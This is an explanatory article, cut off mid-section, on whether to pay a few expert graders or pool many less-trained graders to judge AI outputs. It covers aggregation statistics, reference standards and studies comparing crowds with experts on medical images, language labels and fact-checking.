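# Few elite experts or many moderately qualified graders for judging AI outputs

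## The choice between expert and non-expert graders

People who build or buy AI systems evaluate many kinds of output by paying other people to grade them. They can hire a few highly trained graders or a larger number of less trained ones and combine the grades. This choice is older than AI, and statisticians, doctors, forecasters and voting theorists have worked on versions of it.

Suppose a hospital group has $15,000 to find out which of 500 AI-written answers to patients' medical questions are safe to send. Grading one answer takes ten minutes. A specialist who charges $180 an hour costs $30 an answer, so the group can afford one specialist's verdict on each answer. A medical student who charges $20 an hour costs about $3.33 an answer, so the group could instead get nine students' verdicts on each. These rates are invented, but the specialist's is realistic. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training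 Rate Card*, a running tally of job advertisements, showed median advertised pay for medicine and nursing work of $37 to $180 an hour in early December 2026, depending on the platform. The tally does not separate specialists from students, and the student rate is a guess below its range. Should the hospital group pay for one specialist or nine students to grade each answer?

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) opens by observing that physicians often disagree about whether an AI answer to a health question is up to standard. The paper starts from the seemingly obvious premise that medical answers call for a doctor. In HealthBench, a large collection of such answers, physicians marked each answer as meeting or not meeting a written criterion, usually with two physicians to a case. If physicians often disagree, a hospital's verdict on an answer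 may depend on which specialist read it, and nobody would notice the disagreement if only one specialist read each answer.

A *grader* is a person or model that judges the quality or correctness of an output. An *expert* is a grader with specialist training in the output's subject, such as a cardiologist who marks an answer about heart failure. The term refers only to training, not to how accurate the grader's marks are. A *moderately qualified grader* has some relevant knowledge but no specialist standing. Examples include medical students, generalists and trained crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. A *panel* is the set of graders whose judgments on an item are combined into one verdict, such as nine medical students who mark the same answer.

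When several graders mark the same output, their marks have to be combined into one. If the marks are "safe" and "unsafe", the usual rule is a *majority vote*, in which the panel's verdict is the one that more than half of its members gave. An odd number of members rules out a tie. With three or more categories there may be no majority, so panels usually take the most common mark, the plurality. If the graders give numbers, the panel can take the average or the median, which is the middle score when the scores are ranked.

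The choice between average and median matters. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) points out that an average is meaningful only on a scale that supports arithmetic. Letter grades can be ranked but not added, so a panel that gives A, B and C has a median grade of B but no average. The median is also less sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine students score an answer out of ten, giving 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The average is 7.1 and the median is 7. If one student types 70 instead of 7, the average rises to 14.1, which is above the maximum score, while the median stays at 7.

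Adding graders to a panel reduces their individual error but not their shared error. *Individual error* is the part of a grader's error that is unrelated to the other graders' errors. If one of nine students misreads milligrams as micrograms or clicks the wrong box, the other eight are unlikely to do the same on the same answer, so they outvote the mistake. *Shared error* is the part that graders have in common. If all nine learned a treatment from the same textbook and a later trial discredited it, they will all repeat the textbook's mistake. Experts make both kinds of error too, and when a single specialist marks an answer, the verdict includes all of that specialist's individual error.

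### Agreement and accuracy

Graders *agree* when they give the same answer, and they are *accurate* when their answers are right. Comparing graders with one another is enough to measure agreement, but measuring accuracy requires a separate reference. Such a reference is much harder to get, so people often report agreement as if it were accuracy.

High agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) notes that when the people who mark up scans vary little in their marks, they may usually be right, or the task design may be leading them all to the same wrong mark. The textbook example above would produce a unanimous but wrong verdict, while a panel that splits five to four may still reach the right one.

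The *reference standard* is the answer against which graders are scored. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) gives the medical definition, which is the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present, and equates it with what AI researchers call ground truth. The medical definition is more accurate than the phrase "ground truth" because the best available method can still be poor. The result of an election settles a forecast about it. A biopsy is a good reference standard for whether a mole is cancerous, but it can miss the cancer if the needle samples the wrong spot.

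Most of the hospital's 500 answers can't be checked against anything like a biopsy, and the hospital won't send doubtful answers to patients to see who falls ill. The reference standard will therefore be the opinion of one or more experts, which is common outside AI too. In about a quarter of the papers that *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* covered, the reference was a single expert. The survey calls this problematic because experts disagree on all but the most trivial tasks.

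Using a single expert's verdicts as the reference standard can distort a comparison between experts and crowds. Suppose the hospital's specialist is wrong about 50 of the 500 answers, and the hospital scores a panel of students against the specialist's verdicts. Each verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so whenever the specialist and the panel are both wrong, they agree, and the panel's error is scored as correct.

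| Who marks the 500 answers | Verdicts that are right | Score against the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist, wrong on 50 | 90% | 100% |
| A panel that is never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| A panel wrong on 25 other answers | 95% | 85% |
| A panel wrong on 25 of the specialist's 50 | 95% | 95% |
| A panel wrong on exactly the specialist's 50 | 90% | 100% |

The specialist scores 100% by construction, so no panel can do better. The flawless panel scores 90%, because each of the 50 answers on which it corrects the specialist counts as a mistake. It also scores lower than a panel that repeats half of the specialist's errors, so a crowd gains under this kind of reference standard by making the same mistakes as the expert.

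Researchers who study medical tests have long known that errors in the reference can distort a test's measured accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that, by convention, the reference is treated as fully accurate and any disagreement counts as the test's error. The test can then look worse or better than it is, depending on whether it and the reference tend to be wrong about the same patients. Similarly, if students "reached 90% accuracy" against one specialist's verdicts, the figure measures their agreement with that specialist, and their actual accuracy could be higher or lower.

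Such a measurement is still useful if the claim based on it is limited to what was measured. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, makes this distinction sensibly. Expert markings on an X-ray are an adequate reference for the claim that a program finds what experts see on that X-ray, but not for the claim that it detects the disease. In the hospital's case, a specialist's verdicts can show that students mark answers as the specialist would, but not that they recognise unsafe advice better than the specialist does, which is what the hospital would most like to know before it decides whom to hire.

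Experts have an advantage over a crowd if only the experts' votes help set the reference against which both are scored. Scoring each expert against a reference that excludes their own opinion partly remedies this. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), Duggan, Jin and colleagues had six experts sort short lung ultrasound clips by the bright streaks that indicate congestion, and used the majority verdict as the reference. They also built six more references, each from five experts, and scored each expert against the one that left out that expert's vote. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows the same principle with fewer people. The reference for each of three physicians came from the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two differed.

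This makes the comparison fairer, because no grader is scored against a reference they helped to create. It doesn't correct for shared error, though. Five specialists with the same training can all make the same mistake, and a crowd that gets the answer right will then be marked wrong. Only a reference from outside the graders' opinions, such as a tissue sample or a later outcome, avoids this problem, so it helps to know which kind of reference any comparison between experts and crowds used.

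### Three positions

People who have thought about the hospital's problem tend to favor one of three answers. They disagree mostly about which errors will be common.

One answer is to pool many cheap judgments. Its supporters expect most grading mistakes to be slips that differ from person to person, so nine students can correct each other even if none of them is as good as a specialist. Nine marks also show how much the students disagree, so an output that splits them five to four can be checked again. Pooling only works if the students tend to be right more often than wrong and do not all make the same mistakes.

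The usual starting point for this view is *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), which examined a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Visitors paid sixpence to enter, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards and found that the median of the remaining 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the error was 0.8%. Galton concluded that democratic judgment was more trustworthy than might have been expected.

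Galton's published figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds, 11 pounds above the true weight of 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton worked out only after a reader asked about it, matched the true weight exactly. About half of the competitors missed by 35 pounds or more.

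It is unclear how much we can learn about non-experts from this famous result. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader in Cornwall, wrote to the journal *Nature* that such competitions drew mostly butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged weights for a living, so Galton had recorded the judgment of experts rather than of the general public. Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, replied that there must have been many non-experts, because some 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, the guesses at both ends were so wild, and people like to bet on things they know little about. He admitted that he had no facts to test this, and proposed that future cards include a line for the entrant's occupation. The founding example of crowd wisdom may therefore be an example of pooled expertise. It was also an unusually favourable case, since everyone had paid to enter and wanted the prize, and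 the guesses could be checked against a weight measured on scales.

Others would spend the money on a few top specialists. They argue that the most important errors in a medical answer are those that only a trained person would notice. If an answer recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, and the students have not yet been taught about the interaction, all nine students will pass it. If one of them happens to know better, the other eight will outvote that student. A specialist can also explain what is wrong with an answer and how serious it is, which a vote count does not show. People who hold this view can accept that specialists sometimes make mistakes and disagree. They think ignorance is the larger danger, and that adding more graders with the same gap in their knowledge does not reduce it.

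The remaining option is to test all the candidates, specialists included, and pool the judgments of only those who do well. A group chosen from a larger one by measured accuracy is a *selected crowd*. *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI* (Winn, 2023) describes how Erik Duhaime, as a doctoral student at MIT, came to the idea of repeatedly testing medical students on cases with known answers, dropping those who did badly and combining the opinions of those who did well. Duhaime went on to found Centaur Labs, whose app Duggan and colleagues used to collect their crowd's labels. Anyone with an iPhone could take part, whatever their background, but only labels from people who had recently scored well on clips with known labels counted towards the majority.

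Testing the graders would take half of the hospital's $15,000 budget. Having three specialists each mark the same 50 answers to create an answer key would cost $4,500, and having eighteen students grade those answers as a test would cost another $3,000. The remaining $7,500 would pay for five of the better students to grade each of the other 450 answers, instead of the nine students per answer the hospital could have had without testing. The hospital would be betting that five good graders are more accurate than nine average ones. The test is also only as good as its answer key, so if the three specialists share a mistake, it will favor students who make the same mistake.

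## How pooling judgments cancels individual errors

The hospital's choice between nine untested students and five tested ones depends on how quickly individual errors cancel as a panel grows. The calculation differs for graders who give scores and graders who vote. Most of the results below assume that graders err independently. Real graders seldom do, so pooling their judgments will usually help less than these figures suggest.

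### Averaging scores

Suppose every AI answer has a true quality score out of ten. Each student's score differs from it by some error, and the errors average zero, so students overrate answers as much as they underrate them. The *variance* of a student's scores is the average squared error. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is roughly the size of a typical error.

Call the variance of one student's scores σ². If two students make errors e₁ and e₂ on the same answer, the error of their average score is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and squaring it gives (e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂²)/4. Over many answers, e₁² and e₂² each average σ². The middle term averages zero, because with independent errors the positive and negative products cancel. The variance of the average is therefore 2σ²/4, or half of σ². The same steps for n students give:

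variance of the average score = σ²/n

A panel of n students is as precise as one unbiased specialist when σ²/n equals the specialist's variance, so the number of students needed is σ² divided by the specialist's variance. If a student's typical error is 1.5 points and a specialist's is 0.5, the variances are 2.25 and 0.25, and nine students match the specialist. Each added student helps less than the one before, because the panel's typical error shrinks only with the square root of n. Going from one student to four reduces it from 1.5 points to 0.75, and reaching 0.5 takes five more.

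Giving one specialist and one student equal weight in an average produces a typical error of 0.79 points, which is worse than the specialist alone. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, recommend weighting people by their reliability. The most precise average weights each grader by one divided by their variance. The specialist then counts nine times as much as the student, and the pair's typical error falls to 0.47 points, slightly better than the specialist's own.

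The calculation also works only if the errors average zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this condition essential but suspicious. If students tend to score fluent answers half a point too high, their average score for those answers will be half a point too high no matter how many students the hospital hires.

### Correlation with the truth

Researchers often don't know the variance of each grader's errors. They report instead how closely the scores track a reference standard, as a *correlation*, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no such relationship. Suppose each grader's scores have a correlation of r₁ with the reference, and any two graders' scores have a correlation of c with each other. The average score of k graders then has this correlation with the reference:

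rₖ = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

The derivation starts by rescaling every grader's scores and the reference to a variance of 1. Averaging leaves the scores' covariance with the reference at r₁ but reduces their variance from 1 to (1 + (k − 1)c)/k. This is the sum of the k graders' variances and the k(k − 1) correlations between them, divided by k². Dividing r₁ by the square root of the new variance gives the formula.

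With r₁ = 0.5 and c = 0.4, three graders reach a correlation of 0.65 and nine reach 0.73. No panel, however large, can exceed r₁/√c, which here is 0.79.

Two good graders give similar scores partly because both respond to the true quality of the answer, so c includes signal as well as shared error. If r₁ is 0.5 and the graders' errors are entirely independent, c is r₁², or 0.25. Setting c to 0 in that case would give a panel of nine a correlation of 1.5, which is impossible.

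The *error correlation* measures how strongly two graders' errors are related, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Removing the part of each score that the reference explains gives an error correlation of (c − r₁²)/(1 − r₁²). In the example with c = 0.4, that is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. When a study reports a correlation of 0.4 between graders, their error correlation may therefore be much lower.

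### Majority votes

If graders vote "safe" or "unsafe", there are no scores to average, so their judgments are pooled by majority vote. *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785, states that if voters choose independently between two options and each has the same chance p of being right, with p above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

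Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the exact accuracy for an odd number n of voters as a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for h from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose those h voters from all n. If three students are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, with the factor of 3 included because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

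| Accuracy of each grader | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% | >99.9% |

Nine students who are each right 70% of the time thus match a specialist who is right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, five students do as well as those nine if each is right about 75.5% of the time, so testing is worthwhile if it helps the hospital find students who are at least five or six percentage points better than average.

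A small drop in accuracy takes many more graders to offset. Grofman and colleagues give a formula for this exchange. If N graders have accuracy p, a panel with accuracy p − x needs y extra members to match them:

y = N × 0.25x(2p − 1 − x) / [p(1 − p)(p − x − 0.5)²]

To match one specialist who is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a panel of about 9 students who are each right 70% of the time, 43 at 60% or 176 at 55%. The formula is an approximation that works less well for very accurate specialists. For a specialist at 95%, it gives about 22 students at 70%, but the binomial sum shows that 15 are enough.

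The theorem works because extra votes matter only when the existing vote is close. If two students join a panel of three, they can change the verdict only if the first three split two to one. Suppose each student is right 70% of the time. The first three are wrong by one vote 18.9% of the time, and both newcomers are right 49% of the time, so the newcomers correct 9.3% of all verdicts. The first three are right by one vote 44.1% of the time, and both newcomers are wrong 9% of the time, so they overturn 4.0% of verdicts that were right. The difference of 5.3 percentage points raises the panel's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%.

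When graders are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority verdict less accurate. If each grader is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 26.7% of the time, and a single grader would be better than any panel of them. People who are usually right can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which a lying witness seems honest. Medical students who mark 70% of all answers correctly might be right about only 40% of the confident, well-written answers that contain an outdated dose, and a larger panel would approve more of those answers.

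No one can tell from the votes alone which situation a panel is in. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that when a large group splits 60 to 40, the average voter's accuracy could be either 60% or 40%. The hospital would have to check some answers against a reference standard to find out.

### Weighting unequal graders

An equal vote can waste a specialist's knowledge. If a specialist at 90% joins two students at 70%, the majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the specialist would do better alone. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), examined how best to combine people of different ability. Their solution is a weighted majority vote, in which a grader with accuracy p has this weight:

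w = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the grader's odds of being right. If the two options start out equally likely and the graders err independently, each vote multiplies the odds of the option it supports by that grader's odds of being right. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the panel can add the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

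With natural logarithms, a specialist who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a student who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Two students who disagree with the specialist have a combined weight of 1.69 and are outvoted. Three have 2.54 and narrowly outvote the specialist, but the odds that they are right are only 12.7 to 9, or a 59% chance.

Less accurate graders can be useful even when they can't outvote the best ones. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the better two alone. The best weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%. Under these weights, the better two decide when they agree, and the other three break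 the tie when they don't.

The formula also handles graders who are worse than chance. A grader who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so their vote for "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe". *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), a machine-learning paper that uses the same weights, points out that a consistently wrong grader is as informative as a consistently right one, once their answers are reversed.

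The panel should give extra weight to an option that is more likely from the start. When 90% of the AI answers are safe, "safe" starts with a weight of 2.20, equivalent to one extra specialist's vote. The panel should also consider how bad each mistake would be. A hospital that would much rather withhold a safe answer than send an unsafe one should require more than a bare majority before sending any answer. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers these cases together and shows when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted or larger majority, or the verdict of one expert.

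### Why equal weights often suffice

Calculating the best weights requires each grader's accuracy, which nobody knows exactly, and even perfect weights add little when graders are similar. For example, if five students have accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, their vote is right 84.0% of the time with equal weights and 85.4% with ideal weights. The two rules give different verdicts only when two of the better students disagree with the other three. Grofman and colleagues also report that the best weights improve little on simple majority rule, especially in large groups, though they base this on unpublished work.

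Errors in measuring accuracy can erase such a small gain. A student whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score six or eight out of ten on a test. A score of six gives a weight of 0.41, while a score of eight gives 1.39, more than three times as much. A student who happens to get all ten right receives an infinite weight and overrules everyone else.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, simulated panels of five to see how much testing the log-odds weights need before they beat a cruder weight, the grader's test score minus one half, which never becomes extreme. When the graders' accuracies were chosen to make the cruder weights perform as badly as possible, the log-odds weights did better after about 13 test questions per grader. When the accuracies were random numbers between 0 and 100%, they needed about 60. The hospital's 50-question test would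 fall between these two numbers.

Berend and Kontorovich also tried a correction that makes short tests safer, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each grader's results before computing the weight. A perfect score out of ten then gives a weight of log(11/1), or 2.40, instead of infinity. This version beat both alternatives in the simulation with random accuracies, as theory predicts.

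Equal weights are a poor choice when graders differ widely in accuracy. In the same simulation, majority voting was right only half the time, because as many graders were worse than chance as were better. A sensible compromise would be for the hospital to drop the students who score lowest on its test and weight the rest equally unless their scores are far apart.

### More than two answers

Suppose the hospital replaces "safe" and "unsafe" with three unordered marks for an answer's main problem, which can be its facts, its tone or a missing warning. A student who is right less than half the time could then still be useful. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem from majority to plurality voting. If each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning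 approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

In a large group, each option's share of the vote settles close to the probability that a voter picks it. If each voter picks the right option 40% of the time and each of two wrong options 30% of the time, a thousand votes will split roughly 400, 300 and 300. The right option gets the most votes even though each voter is wrong more often than right, because the wrong votes are divided between two options.

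Small panels benefit much less. List and Goodin calculated the chance that the right option wins outright, without a tie:

| Chance of choosing each option, right one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 66.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% |

In the top row, eleven voters do barely better than one. The voters in the row below are no more accurate individually, but pooling their votes helps more because 30% of them choose the most popular wrong option, instead of 35%. To predict whether plurality voting will help, the hospital would need to know how many students make the most common mistake, as well as how many are right.

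When marks have a natural order, such as "send", "edit first" and "withhold", the panel can take the median. A theorem by Morreau (2021), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that the median becomes more reliable as the panel grows if each grader has less than a 50% chance of marking too high and less than a 50% chance of marking too low. For example, if students mark correctly 40% of the time, too high 35% and too low 25%, the median of nine marks is right 78% of the time.

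### What each result assumes

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Variance of an average falls as 1/n | Errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance for every grader |
| Correlation formula for rₖ | Every grader has the same variance and the same r₁, and every pair has the same c; errors may be correlated |
| Condorcet's jury theorem | There are two options, votes are independent, and every grader has the same accuracy, above 50% |
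| Log-odds weights | There are two options, equally likely at the start; votes are independent; accuracies are known and do not depend on which option is right |
| Plurality voting | Votes are independent, graders have the same probabilities, and each favors the right option over every single wrong one |
| Median of ordered marks | Marks are independent, graders have the same probabilities, and fewer than half of the marks err in either direction |

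Independence requires more than keeping graders apart, because one misleading answer can fool students who never meet.

All of these results also assume that a grader's accuracy stays the same as the panel grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in large, anonymous groups may feel less responsible and put in less effort. If nine students read an answer less carefully because they know others will mark it too, and their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, the panel is right 83% of the time instead of 90%, about the same as a panel of five careful students.

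## How many non-experts it takes to match one expert

The hospital can calculate how many students would replace a specialist only if it knows how accurate they are and how closely their errors are related. Several research groups have instead measured the number directly, by collecting many judgments of the same items and counting how many non-experts it took to do as well as one expert. Their results range from two non-experts to more than the largest number they tested.

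### Language tasks on Mechanical Turk

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for small payments. They bought ten labels per item on five language tasks that already had expert answers. In one task, workers scored each of 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions and from −100 to 100 for overall tone.

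Six experts had scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues correlated each expert's scores with the average of the other five. They then averaged the scores of every possible group of up to ten workers and correlated those averages with the experts' averages.

| What graders scored | One worker | Ten workers | One expert | Workers needed to match an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.444 | 0.675 | 0.459 | 2 |
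| Disgust | 0.537 | 0.746 | 0.583 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.563 | 0.776 | 0.645 | 2 |
| Overall tone | 0.530 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.340 | 0.632 | 0.596 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.201 | 0.496 | 0.464 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.418 | 0.689 | 0.711 | More than 10 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.694 | 0.603 | 4 |

The number of workers needed to match an expert depends on how good the workers are and how well the experts agree with each other. Single workers did about equally well on anger and fear, but the experts agreed much less about anger. Two workers could therefore match an expert on anger, while ten could not on fear. The experts agreed about as little on surprise as on anger, but matching one took nine workers because a single worker's scores had a correlation of only 0.201 with the experts' scores.

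The correlation formula from the previous section fits the averages well. The correlation rises from 0.433 for one worker to 0.694 for ten, so the correlation c between two workers must satisfy:

0.694 = 0.433 × √(10 / (1 + 9c))

This gives a c of about 0.32. With that value, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.618 for four workers, and Snow and colleagues measured 0.613. The workers' calculated error correlation is about 0.16, which would limit their correlation with the experts to 0.76, however many workers were used. The same calculation for fear alone suggests that about fifteen workers would match an expert, though nobody tested a panel of that size.

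Pooled workers also did well on the other four tasks. When they rated how similar 30 pairs of words were, the average of ten workers had a correlation of 0.952 with published scores, against 0.958 for ten people in an earlier study. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, a vote of ten was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such pairs. Ten workers put pairs of events in the right order 94% of the time, but there was no expert figure to compare. Snow and colleagues had reduced that task's original fourteen possible relations between events to "before" and "after".

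In the last task, workers decided whether the word "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their vote differed from the expert answer on one of 177 examples, a sentence about the Egyptian president's visit to Libya. An automatic comparison counted this as the workers' mistake, but the expert answer, "head of a company", was wrong, and nine of the ten workers had rejected it.

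The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total, but Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Its workers had also changed since 2008. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that researchers in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46% of them were using AI models to complete their tasks. Ten workers who all consult the same model may provide little more information than one.

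### Skin lesions

Skin lesions allow a stricter test than emotions because a tissue sample can show what a lesion is. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) analysed votes on 1,511 close-up images of lesions. Tissue samples had confirmed all the cancers, but some of the harmless lesions had been classified by follow-up over two years or by expert agreement.

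The votes came from 315 users of DiagnosUs, the Centaur Labs app that Duggan and colleagues also used. About 65% had no experience in dermatology, although more than half were medical students and 4% were attending physicians. They had 20 seconds to assign each image to one of seven types, such as melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole). Duhaime and other colleagues had already published results from the same votes in 2023. Centaur Labs sells this kind of labelling to medical institutions, so Duhaime, its founder, had a commercial interest in the outcome.

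Users got a lot of practice, because three out of every four images came from a training set and the app showed the right answer after each of these. Users did not know beforehand which images were for training. Each day, the ten who did best on the training images won $1 to $40.

A single vote on a test image was right 56.9% of the time, and a plurality of eight votes was right 74.9% of the time. In an earlier study, dermatologists averaged 74.7%, with a range of 70.8% to 78.6% around that figure, so it takes roughly eight votes to match an average dermatologist. Using all the votes, about 24 per image, raised accuracy by only another 3.3 percentage points, to 78.2%.

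Calling every lesion a nevus would have been right 60.1% of the time, which is more often than a single vote was. Hasan and colleagues therefore also report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates for the seven lesion types so that rare types count as much as common ones. Always answering "nevus" gives a balanced accuracy of about 14%, compared with 53.9% for one vote, 73.7% for eight and 78.2% for all the votes.

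Selecting users by their training scores reduced the number needed from eight to one. When Hasan and colleagues counted, for each image, only the vote of the best-scoring user who had seen it, accuracy was 78.0%, above the dermatologists' average. With the seven best users, accuracy was 80.3%. Balanced accuracy with only the best user was just 69.0%, however, so relying on one user missed many of the rarer lesions that a larger panel identified.

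The more accurate users voted more often, so the average vote was right 58.1% of the time, even though the average user was right on only 42.7% of test images. About a fifth of the users gave more than three-quarters of all answers. If the hospital recruited eight people at random and had each grade every item, it should expect worse results than Hasan and colleagues got from eight votes.

Eight crowd votes cost about as much as one judgment from a dermatologist working at the same speed would. Prizes came to $1,750 for 143,209 votes, or 1.2 cents each, but only 35,703 of those votes were on test images. Each vote on a test image therefore cost about 4.9 cents, and eight cost 39 cents. Users took 8.5 seconds per image on average, and a dermatologist who worked at that speed for $180 an hour would cost 43 cents per image. Neither figure includes recruitment, and the crowd's figure also leaves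 out the cost of running the app. When a task takes seconds, a crowd may be useful mainly because specialists have no time for it.

A study from Vienna, *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020), also found that eight non-experts matched one expert. Participants sorted 4,216 images into the same seven types on a training website. One non-expert was right 58.6% of the time, eight non-experts together 68.5% and one expert 68.4%. But "non-expert" here meant anyone with ten years or less of experience with the magnifying instrument doctors use to examine skin, and about 44% of the site's registered users were board-certified dermatologists. The result therefore applies more to less experienced doctors than to the general public.

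The eight non-experts in Vienna matched one expert but made different kinds of mistakes. They recognised 76.9% of the malignant lesions, compared with 74.0% for one expert, but correctly cleared only 80.1% of the harmless ones, compared with 85.8%. A clinic that replaced the expert with this panel would miss slightly fewer cancers but send more people with harmless lesions for further tests.

### Ultrasound clips and skin features

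The lung ultrasound study had no tissue samples to check answers against, so its result depends on how it scored the experts. When the reference included every expert's vote, the crowd agreed with it on 87.9% of the 198 test clips and the experts averaged 85.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the six experts did better than the crowd. When Duggan and colleagues removed each expert's own vote from the reference, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, the crowd scored 87.4%, and no expert did better than the crowd.

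About seven opinions were enough to come close to the crowd's best score, counting only opinions from users whose recent score was at least 80%. About a third of opinions passed this filter, so getting seven meant collecting around twenty.

The crowd was best at recognising healthy lungs, which made up 70% of the test clips. It matched the experts' majority verdict on 99.3% of those clips, compared with 91.5% for individual experts. On clips with a few separate bright streaks, a subtler sign of congestion, the crowd matched the majority verdict only half the time, and individual experts did so 63.9% of the time. There were just 36 such clips, so the gap is uncertain, but Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that crowds may be worse at finding subtle signs. If the hospital's 500 answers are mostly safe, a panel of students could similarly score well overall while missing many of the unsafe ones.

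The feedback seems to have helped. Users' agreement with the reference rose to about 80% after they had seen about 75 test clips, while the experts' agreement stayed roughly constant. Some of this rise may have come from weaker users giving up. The average user still did not reach the average expert's level, so even after practice, users' judgments had to be pooled to match an expert's.

In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) used the same app to ask which visual features a skin lesion had, such as dots, lines or blood vessels. Their preparations show how researchers can make a task suitable for a crowd, though they did not count how many users match an expert. Twenty experts had first looked for 31 detailed features and often disagreed about which were present. The researchers merged the features into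 nine groups and dropped three that were still too unreliable. The crowd then answered yes or no for one group at a time, and the researchers excluded users who scored below 83% on images with clear answers.

The remaining users agreed well with the pooled verdict of five dermatologists, with median *kappa* values from 0.71 to 0.84 across the six groups (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On blood vessels, users agreed more with each other (0.80) than with the dermatologists (0.73). Kentley and colleagues point out that the app's tutorial had left out several kinds of vessel. Users are likely to share any mistakes this omission caused. Centaur Labs was among the authors' affiliations, as it was for the ultrasound study.

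### Two fact-checking studies with different results

Judging news articles is more like judging the hospital's AI answers than judging images is, because graders have to decide whether written claims are true. Two research groups tested crowds on news in 2021 and reached different conclusions.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected, mostly because they seemed likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour. 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk read only the headlines and opening sentences, spending about 36 seconds on each article, though half also saw who had published it. Each crowd had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

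The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating of eight laypeople who saw the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. It took twelve laypeople to do as well when they didn't see the publisher's name. With 22 laypeople who saw the publisher, the correlation reached 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' correlation with each other. A crowd of ten cost about $0.90 per article.

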